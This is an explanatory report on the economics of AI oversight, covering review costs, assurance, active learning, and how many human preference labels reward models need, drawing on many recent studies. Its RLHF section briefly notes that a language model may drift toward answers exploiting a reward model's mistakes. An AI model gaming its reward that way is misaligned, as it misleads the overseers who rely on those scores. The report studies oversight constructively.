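# How the Cost of Overseeing an AI System Changes from Training to Deployment

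## What oversight costs are made of

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what the system does or produces in order to accept, reject or change it. People oversee a system in training when they judge which of two draft answers is better. They oversee it in use when a radiologist reads an AI-written scan report before it goes into a patient's file, or when an engineer approves a change to a program. The costs include wages for reviewers, computing power for automated checks, test runs, and repairs when a check finds a fault. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

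People disagree about how this cost changes over a system's life. Some expect it to shrink because a new system has the most to learn about what its overseers want. As it learns, they can label fewer examples, let routine actions through without review, and leave more checking to software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI systems that do AI research, lists similar reasons: more capable systems may make fewer errors than people, their logs make their work easier to audit, and AI tools may check that work more cheaply than people can.

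The opposing view is that the cost must grow with the system's abilities. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that more computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which stay scarce. As a result, machines do more than people can check. Chan and colleagues also give reasons for this view: automated researchers produce more work per hour to review, people may find that work harder to follow, and each decision may carry higher stakes.

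### Finding a fault and fixing it

Correction means changing the system, or undoing its action, after oversight finds a fault. Some authors treat correction as part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues, for example, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they count retraining as an intervention. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact.

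It is useful to count the cost of finding a fault separately from the cost of fixing it, because the two arise at different times and often fall on different people. A radiologist who rewords an AI-written report before signing it is doing review. If the hospital later notices that the software's accuracy has slipped, the supplier's work to retrain it counts as correction.

### Who pays

The developer pays for most oversight before release. In training, the unit of cost is the label, a single human judgment used to train the system, such as which of two answers is better. According to the technology news site The Information, AI companies buy training data from specialist firms, which hire experts in fields like medicine, law and software engineering to produce it. Fortune (2024) described labelling as a rising and often overlooked cost, alongside the better-known expense of chips. Developers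 also pay for testing before release, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

The organisation that deploys the system often tests it again on its own cases, then pays to monitor it. Gaube and colleagues divide this monitoring into layers whose staff can work for different employers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a system designer tracks the software's performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining.

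Repairs fall to whoever can make them. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that its software missed, but it usually cannot retrain a model that it rents from someone else. If nobody can undo the action, the person harmed bears the loss unless liability law shifts it to someone else. It is sometimes unclear who would pay for oversight. Manheim and Homewood note that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download will generally not oversee what others deploy. Responsibility is also divided for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running commands, to complete a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

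### How labels become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using labels to shape a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on good answers that people wrote. They then ask people to choose the better of two model-generated answers, many times over, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it may otherwise drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

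A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It learns from people's choices between answers. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a user asked two models who the South African president was. The user preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source to the one that said "Jacob Zuma". Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of further answers for the price of the computing, so developers pay people for a batch of labels instead of a label for every output. They can also reduce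 the number of labels by choosing carefully which cases people label.

### The cost equation

The components add up as follows, for any fixed period such as a year:

**total oversight cost = decisions × review share × cost per review + monitor computing + testing + correction**

The review share is the fraction of the system's decisions that a person or a costly checker examines, and the cost per review is the time or money needed to judge one decision. In training, the decisions are the model's practice outputs, and each label counts as a review. A monitor is an automated checker that examines a deployed system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states. Testing covers trials before release and any repeats after the system changes.

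The share of decisions that people review depends on what one chooses to count as a decision, especially with agents. If an agent runs forty commands to finish each task and a reviewer reads only the final result, the reviewer has checked every task but only one command in forty. Comparisons between years therefore mean little unless they use the same unit. In practice, people still do much of the oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

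The terms also affect each other. A monitor usually escalates doubtful cases to a more expensive check or to a person, so a more sensitive monitor raises the review share. Cutting reviews saves money immediately, but the faults that reviewers would have caught may add to correction costs later.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the data company Scale AI, uses a similar equation. It defines the average cost of a case as the cost of running the agent plus the review share times the cost of a review. This includes the agent's running cost, which is strictly a cost of doing the work rather than overseeing it, and leaves out testing and later repairs. The paper also treats the cost per review as constant, but warns that real effort may vary a good deal from case to case. One likely reason is that when a system sends only its doubtful cases to people, those cases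 may be harder than average.

A hypothetical company illustrates the equation. Its AI system makes one million decisions in an early year and 100 million in a later year. In the later year, the company reviews a far smaller share of the decisions, but each review costs more. The example leaves out the costs of monitor computing, testing and correction.

| Invented figures | Early year | Later year |
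|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1 million | 100 million |
| Review share | 20% | 1% |
| Cost per review | $2 | $5 |
| Number of reviews | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Total cost of reviews | $400,000 | $5 million |
| Review cost per decision | 40 cents | 5 cents |

The cost of oversight per decision fell from 40 cents to 5 cents, but the total rose 12.5-fold, so the same case can be used to argue that oversight gets cheaper or that it gets more expensive. To keep the total at $400,000, the company would have had to cut its review share to 0.08%, or one decision in 1,250.

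### Three costs that people confuse

Cost per decision matters to a manager deciding whether to give the system one more task. Total cost matters to whoever has to find the reviewers, who in the example must check five times as many cases. Neither figure measures how well the checking works, so one also needs the cost of holding assurance constant. Assurance is the confidence, at a stated level, that the failure rate is below a stated bound, such as 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a hundred goes wrong.

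Suppose that the invented company picks cases for review at random, that reviewers catch every error they look at, and that the system gets 1% of its decisions wrong in both years. The failure rate after review is then 0.8% in the early year and 0.99% in the later one. To get back to 0.8%, the company would again have to review 20% of its decisions, at a cost of $100 million. But if the system had improved slightly, so that it got about 0.81% of decisions wrong, the $5 million would be enough. The cost of constant assurance therefore depends heavily on the system's error rate, which the company's accounts don't show. Part of the money spent on testing goes toward measuring that rate with enough confidence to rely on it.

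Chatrath and colleagues measured something close to this third cost. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and any verdict below a chosen confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

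OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to pass, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the paper's formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, against about 78% of GPT-5.4's. How much review is needed to reach a given level of reliability therefore depends on how well wrong answers can be identified, as well as on how many there are.

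Much of the human work in oversight can go toward assurance alone, as GLM-5.2, another system in the study, illustrates. With 10.9% of cases under review, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the lower end of the estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. Passing would have required reviewing 32.0% of cases, roughly three times as much human work, even though the system may already have been reliable enough.

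These figures rest on the researchers' assumption that clinicians would give the right answer 90% of the time, since no clinicians reviewed the cases. That assumption largely explains why every system needed review of more than 90% of cases once the target reached 85%. The researchers added a safety margin of five points when choosing thresholds, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the most that the assumed review could achieve. Comparisons at a single target are also rough, because some systems give only a few distinct levels of confidence and the threshold can move only in large steps.

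### When spending falls because checking falls

Oversight spending can fall because the system has become more reliable, because checks have become cheaper, or because the organisation is checking less. The accounts show the same drop in each case. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight a process needs from how much it gets, and call the difference the oversight gap. An organisation with the staff and tools to check may still choose not to because of the expense, in which case its spending falls while the gap widens.

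Firms have an ongoing incentive to cut back on oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight can add significant costs to deploying agents and undermine the main reason for buying them, their ability to work on their own. Catalini and colleagues go further and argue that deploying unverified systems can become rational for a firm, because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

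Sometimes checking less is the right decision. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text adventure game, where the underlying models already have safeguards and a bad output does little extra harm. They ask developers in such cases to say openly that they are forgoing oversight and to set out the costs and benefits, because developers could also call a system harmless as an excuse to avoid oversight.

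Distinguishing a real saving from a cut in checking requires evidence about the errors that got through. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track oversight with several measures, including records of how researchers spend their time and retrospective studies of how well oversight worked. The time records are fairly easy to collect, while they rate the retrospective studies as the most laborious of the set.

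## How choosing the cases to label saves labels

In active learning, the learning algorithm selects which cases people label. A developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled cases, such as a million customer messages, and has people label a small random batch. The developer trains a model on that batch and runs it over the rest of the pool to find the cases where its predictions are least certain. People label those, the developer retrains the model on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the money runs out. In the alternative, passive learning, people label cases drawn at random.

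A developer can measure how unsure a model is in several ways. The simplest is to use the model's own probabilities, so that a person labels a message the model rates 51% likely to be a complaint before one it rates 98% likely. Another is to train several models on different samples of the labeled cases and pick the new cases on which they disagree most. Either way, the developer avoids paying for labels that the model could already have predicted.

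### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Suppose every case has a score between 0 and 1, and people accept all cases below some cut-off and reject all cases above it. The scores are spread evenly, people never make mistakes, and the developer wants to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. From random labels, the developer learns only that the cut-off lies between the highest accepted case and the lowest rejected one. With 1,000 random cases, neighbouring scores are about 0.001 apart on average, so the developer needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

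An active learner starts with a case at 0.5. If people accept it, the cut-off is in the upper half, and the next case to label is at 0.75. Each label halves the remaining interval, so after ten labels it is 1/1,024 wide. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) explains that, in general, an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. Reducing the error to one in a million would take about a million random labels, or about 20 chosen ones. If all learning worked like this, higher accuracy would add almost nothing to the cost of labels.

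### Where halving fails

The saving disappears if people instead accept everything except the cases in one narrow band, which covers a thousandth of the line and could be anywhere. Learning that people accept the case at 0.5 then rules out very few of the band's possible positions. The developer has to find a case in the band before it can start halving the search, and that takes on the order of 1,000 labels whichever algorithm chooses the cases. After that, two short searches find the band's edges. A rare fault that affects one unusual kind of case resembles the band more than the cut-off.

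Theorists use a number called the disagreement coefficient to tell such problems apart. Take all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a fraction r of cases, and find the share of cases on which at least one of them disagrees with the best rule. The coefficient, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines it, is the highest value that this ratio reaches for any r:

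**disagreement coefficient = highest value of (share of cases in dispute ÷ r)**

In the cut-off problem, the rules within 0.001 of the best one place the cut-off at most 0.001 to either side, so they differ on only 0.002 of the line and the coefficient is 2. As the model improves, the region that still needs labels shrinks in proportion. In the band problem, any other band of the same width differs from the true one on at most 0.002 of cases. Together those bands cover the whole line, so the rules still differ on every case and the coefficient is at least 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500.

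Many active learning algorithms choose only from the cases in dispute, so a high coefficient means that they may need many labels. A high coefficient can also make a problem look harder than it is. Price and Zhou describe a set of rules in which most cases can each distinguish only one rule from the rest, while a few cases each split the rules in half. With 1,024 rules, labeling ten cases of the second kind identifies the right rule. But an algorithm that checks only whether a case is in dispute treats both kinds alike, and may use around 100 labels before the more useful cases help it much.

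According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), savings as large as those in the cut-off example typically appear only when the rules are fairly simple and the noise in the labels is of a favourable kind.

### Noisy labels

A single wrong label can ruin the search for a cut-off. If a reviewer wrongly accepts the case at 0.5, the algorithm never returns to the half of the line that contains the right answer. Reviewers make mistakes and disagree, and sometimes no rule the model can learn fits all their judgments. The noise rate is the error rate of the best rule the model could learn, so it covers both problems.

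Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved a limit on how many labels active learning can save when labels are noisy. Let η be the noise rate and ε the extra error the developer will tolerate on top of it. In the worst case, an active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the model's rules are. A learner that labels randomly chosen cases needs on the order of dη/ε². The result holds for noise rates up to 25% and values of ε up to half the noise rate.

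The following figures assume a noise rate of 10% and a flexibility of d = 10. They leave out constant factors, so the ratios matter more than the counts.

| Extra error tolerated | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Choosing the cases cuts the number of labels needed by 90% in every row, but that number still grows a hundredfold when the tolerated error falls from 1% to 0.1%. Cleaner labels also reduce it a great deal. At a noise rate of 1%, the last row would require 100,000 random labels or 1,000 chosen ones.

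The proof uses a situation in which most cases have an obvious label and reviewers are almost evenly split on the rest. With 10% noise and a tolerated error of 1%, the split is about 58 to 42. The learner has to find out which label most reviewers favor for each kind of doubtful case, which is like testing a coin for a slight bias. Halving the margin between the two sides quadruples the number of labels needed. Active learning can skip the obvious cases, but it still needs many labels for the doubtful ones because reviewers disagree about them.

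Choosing which cases to label may even make matters worse by concentrating on cases where either label is almost equally likely, which *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls "noise-seeking". The paper's algorithm restores the large savings by letting the model decline to answer such cases. Someone may still have to decide them when the system is in use, so part of the labeling work saved could return as review work.

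For about two decades, researchers did not know whether active learning could beat labeling randomly chosen cases on every noisy problem. Earlier general guarantees included a factor such as the disagreement coefficient, so they established a saving only on some problems. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the leading term, the part of the label count that dominates as the tolerated error shrinks. With the best algorithm, this term is always smaller than it is for randomly chosen cases, and the ratio of the two is proportional to the noise rate. At 10% noise, the term is roughly a tenth as large, again leaving out constants.

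The result doesn't guarantee a saving at every level of accuracy, because the other terms can dominate when the noise is low or the tolerated error is large. The band problem has no noise, and choosing cases there saves almost no labels before the first hit.

### Google's advertising study

Google has tested active learning on advertisements that break its rules. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a language model first labels a large set of ads from a written description, for example of clickbait. Software then clusters similar ads, separately for those labeled clickbait and those labeled benign, and finds where the two sets of clusters overlap. From each overlap, it sends experts pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. Some of the experts' labels train the model and the rest test it. The process repeats until the model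 agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The researchers tried this with two small versions of Google's Gemini model on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

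| Model size and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 ads labelled by experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved substantially, while the smaller one did about as well as before with far fewer labels. But the study changed both which ads received labels and who labelled them. The crowd workers' labels were much noisier, with a kappa against the experts of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The study had no comparison group of randomly chosen ads labelled by experts, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of ads.

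Choosing the ads probably mattered, because clickbait makes up less than 1% of the ads Google sees. A random sample of 400 would contain at most about four clickbait ads, whereas about 40% of the chosen ads were examples of the content the model had to find. All the scores come from these chosen ads, though, so they don't show how often the models err on ordinary traffic.

Counting only the training ads also leaves out some of the human work. On the easier task, the experts labelled about 250 more ads for testing, for a total of about 650, and each ad was rated by a pair of experts, which makes about 1,300 judgments. By that count, the new method saves money on labels if an expert's judgment costs less than about 77 times as much as a crowd worker's. Krause and Chang add that they needed a kappa above 0.8 among the experts to outperform crowd labels reliably, which fits the theory's emphasis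 on clean labels.

Studies that change only the choice of cases tend to find smaller savings. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested one version of their method on five standard data sets. It used 40% to 82% of the available labels. Compared with a model trained on all the labels, its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher.

Recent results on language tasks are weaker still. *ALPET* (2025) used 50 to 500 labels to train models to spot Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, in languages with little training data. Choosing the cases often gave only marginal gains over random sampling. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier work on translation had found no advantage over random sampling with 100 to 500 examples. They found that neither the informativeness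 nor the diversity of the chosen examples correlated with the model's later performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with the model's earlier training mattered more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in improving on random sampling for the preference labels that developers use to train language models.

### Reusing the labels for a later model

Labels often outlast the model used to choose which cases to label. A developer who replaces the model every year would like to keep last year's labels, but those labels cover the cases that were difficult for the old model, which may not be the most useful ones for the new model.

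*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested this with three types of model and four collections of text, including film reviews and customer reviews. When the same model chose the cases and learned from them, active learning beat labelling randomly chosen cases in 60.9% of comparisons. When a different model learned from the chosen cases, it did so in only 37.5%. In one of the worst results, a model reached 65.2% accuracy with cases chosen by another model, compared with 74.1% with random cases. However, when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text, chosen cases consistently beat random ones even after a change of model.

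Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA, two language models of similar size and ability, could not be used to choose cases for each other. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) linked the success of reusing labeled cases to how similar the old and new models' choices would be.

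*Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training image classifiers on cases chosen by a separate method. The labels helped even classifiers that had played no part in the selection, but the gain was about half as large for those least like the classifier used to select the cases. The advantage over simpler methods also shrank as the number of labels grew, and on ImageNet, a large image collection, it had disappeared by about 100 labels per class. Switching image classifiers is probably a smaller change than replacing a language model with a newer one, so a developer who expects to change models has reason to label some randomly chosen cases too.

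### Costs outside the label count

The theory is about the number of labels and mostly leaves out the computing needed to choose which cases to label. In every round, the developer has to retrain the model and run it over the remaining pool. Methods that compare several models multiply this work. Lowell and colleagues used committees of ten models, but left them out of their tests on the largest data set because training them had become impractical. There are also theoretical limits. Price and Zhou's algorithm comes within a known factor of the fewest possible labels, but they proved that doing better in general is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

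The first labels cost money too. A new model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases matter, so Lowell and colleagues began by labelling a random 2.5% of the pool, or about 210 film-review sentences. Developers also need labels for randomly chosen cases to find out whether active learning is working, and Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting many of them would defeat the purpose of the method. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language researchers, found that doubts about active learning's effectiveness and the effort of setting up labelling tools continued to deter people from using it.

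For oversight, the most serious gap is that this method can miss faults about which the model is confidently wrong. In a small example from Price and Zhou, the first four of eight cases should be rejected and the last four accepted. The learner gives 90% of its confidence to a rule that accepts all eight, and nearly all the rest to a rule that accepts the first four and rejects the last four. The two rules disagree only about the last four, so the learner requests labels for those, and the labels support the rule that accepts everything. That rule is wrong about the first four cases, but the learner had no reason to check them because both rules accept them.

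Price and Zhou's algorithm eventually recovers because it later tests the leading rule against one that had looked very unlikely. A developer who stops labelling once the model seems confident would miss the fault. Google's method could have a similar weakness. If the model groups a new kind of clickbait with the benign ads, the clusters may not overlap, and the method may then not send those ads to an expert.

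One remedy is to give every case some chance of selection. Beygelzimer and colleagues do this, then weight each label by the inverse of the case's chance, so a case with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. The weights also let the developer estimate the error rate on ordinary cases from a set of unusual ones. But giving every case a chance limits how many labels the method saves. In one version, every case has at least a 10% chance of selection, so people must label at least a tenth of the cases on average, however much the model has learned.

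## How many human judgments a reward model needs

A reward model learns from choices between pairs of answers, so a developer has to decide which pairs people should compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and a reward model scored the rest. The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about clips for which the models' predictions differed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes such disagreement as the most common measure of uncertainty for choosing comparisons.

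The 1% figure depends partly on how long the agents practised, since the same comparisons would make up a smaller share of a longer run. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given level of performance is a better measure of human effort.

### How one comparison changes the scores

The formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The Bradley-Terry formula has an equivalent form:

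**probability of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))**

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, their exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the model gives A a probability of 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or 82%, of being chosen. Once a person has chosen, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. Both changes are proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.18 if the person picks A and 0.82 if they pick B. A label that the model could already predict therefore changes it very little.

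As Zhou and Biyik point out, a comparison provides at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. Many provide less, even when the model can't predict the choice. Suppose a developer has 100 reward models, half of which give answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B and half a 10% chance. The average is 50%, and a person's choice provides about 0.53 bits about which half is right. If all 100 models give A a 50% chance, perhaps because the two answers are equally good, the average is the same but the choice provides no information about which model is right.

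### Google DeepMind's test with Gemma

The largest recent reduction in human judgments comes from a team at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model and compared four algorithms. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64.

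| Algorithm | Answers that people compare | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two answers from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two answers from the latest model, which changes every 400 batches | From scratch every 400 batches, on all labels so far |
| Online RLHF | Two random picks from 16 answers by the current model | After every batch |
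| Information-directed exploration | The pair, out of 16 answers by the current model, with the most uncertain outcome | After every batch |

Online training of this kind tends to improve a language model for a while and then ruin it. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, which together added less than 5% to its size. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and for each pair every small network predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The algorithm selects for labeling the pair on which these predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The predictions varied most for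 "positive" against "Neutral." and least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would reveal nothing of interest.

The researchers scored each model by how often its answers beat those of the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Earlier studies, on a narrower range of prompts, had reported reducing the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

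The tenfold saving comes from both online learning and the choice of pairs, and the researchers credit each with large gains. The offline method uses labels only on the starting model's answers, while the new one collects labels on fresh answers and updates both models continually.

The experiment also simulated all the human choices, using a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team used a large model so that the choices would be hard for Gemma to predict, as real ones might be. But the simulator drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model being trained also uses to represent human choices. Real people may be less consistent, so the reduction in judgments could be smaller in practice.

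Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a thousandfold reduction. They fitted a curve to each method's results, assuming that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, and extrapolated both curves. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the new method's curve to five times the range of the data and the offline curve to 5,000 times. Small errors in the fitted slopes could greatly change the result.

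### Which pairs are worth labelling

Which pairs are most useful depends on what the developer wants to train. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt in a public collection, then applied different rules for choosing which two answers to compare. A large language model judged each pair. The researchers used the resulting labels to turn a model with 8 billion parameters into a reward model, and also to improve the original model as a chat model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

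| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain as a chat model | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely good answer and a likely bad one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

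The gains are in points out of 100 on standard benchmarks, where the chat model started at 50.6 and the reward model at 29.0. The researchers treat differences as noise if they are less than 0.8 points for chat models or 2 points for reward models.

Their two new rules are meant to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of the complete data set. Random pairs also worked fairly well for reward models, which the researchers take as a sign that variety matters more there than a clear gap in quality.

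The last rule in the table needs no judgments because it assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best chat model, though a single benchmark accounted for much of that model's lead. It also produced by far the worst reward model, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods. A developer who wants a reward model to check many kinds of output can't rely on this rule.

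Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a collection. The hardest pairs are those whose answers people find almost equally good, so their approach is nearly the opposite of looking for large gaps. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the difference in score within each pair. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the preferred answer is already clear and the pair needs no more labels. The algorithm chooses the pair whose range must shrink most to exclude zero.

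Zhao and Jun work through a case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair's scores differ by only ε and the rest have a clear winner. An algorithm that tries to reduce uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, 100 pairs would take 10,000 labels against 200 if ε is 0.1, and 1,000,000 against 10,100 if ε is 0.01. Their algorithm avoids wasting labels on the easy pairs, but the near-tie still needs many labels, for the same reason that noisy labels limit active learning in general. Zhao and Jun also prove that, if the score differences are not too large, the main term of a related algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible.

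The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is not how developers usually train large reward models. But the researchers also tested the method on real human choices from Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final scoring layer. Their method predicted people's choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. The scoring layer also tended to do better at picking the best of eight answers, though some differences were within the margin of error.

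The two recommendations are compatible because their goals differ. Large gaps in quality give a chat model clear examples of what to imitate and what to avoid. A reward model learns to make finer distinctions from near-ties, but the labels for these are noisier.

Tournaments are another way to find close pairs. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and tried to recover the scores from comparisons. Their best method worked like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, so the tournament method reduced the number of comparisons by about 86%.

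Comparing 100 items in a simulation is easier than training a reward model. The items form only 4,950 different pairs, and the simulation contained no text or people. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. A tournament also runs in rounds, so someone has to process each round's results before labelling can resume, while a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

### When random pairs do as well

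Some experiments have found no benefit from choosing which pairs of answers to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested this approach, called active selection, on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, an AI judge compared some of them, and the researchers trained the model on the results with DPO. With one model, Qwen3-1.7B, active selection did worse than random selection under two of three judges and made no statistically significant difference under the third. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

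These results conflict with the DeepMind study less than they seem to. Both methods in *Random Is Hard to Beat* used labels on fresh answers from the current model, so the random baseline already had one of the main advantages that Asghari and colleagues had over offline training. The selection rules also differed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one rule, which chose prompts on which the language model was unsure, then pairs of answers with a large gap in estimated reward, and used no ensemble of reward models.

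Active selection did help with Gemma-2B, a small model that was prone to collapse. When the model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random pairs reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 points on average, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. Choosing pairs may therefore be worth the computing time for a fragile model as protection against failed runs, even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels.

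Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also do worse than choosing them at random. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found this when ranking finished models rather than training a reward model. A different method, which used a language model to estimate how likely people were to prefer each answer, beat random selection by up to about 9%.

In tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the label is the correct answer, and training rewards a language model for reaching it. The results depend heavily on how training handles the problems without labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. For the rest, the model could use its own most common answer as a substitute.

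A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 36.5 across six mathematics benchmarks when it trained only on its own answers. Adding correct answers for a random 20% of problems did not improve the average, which was 35.5. Choosing the problems by two simple rules based on the model's uncertainty gave 36.2 and 36.9. Training on wrong answers reinforced the model's mistakes, which produced more wrong answers, until training collapsed.

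The researchers' own method reached 43.6 with the same number of labels, close to the 44.6 of a model trained with the correct answer to every problem. It keeps the model's answers that it predicts are reliable, then obtains labels for the problems where a correction would change training most, and discards the rest. Discarding probably accounts for part of the gain, because the simpler methods also improved when they trained only on their labelled problems. The gap was wider for a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 37.1 with the method and 41.1 with full labelling. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method matched full labelling once it had correct answers for 40% of the problems.

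### Why labelling has to continue

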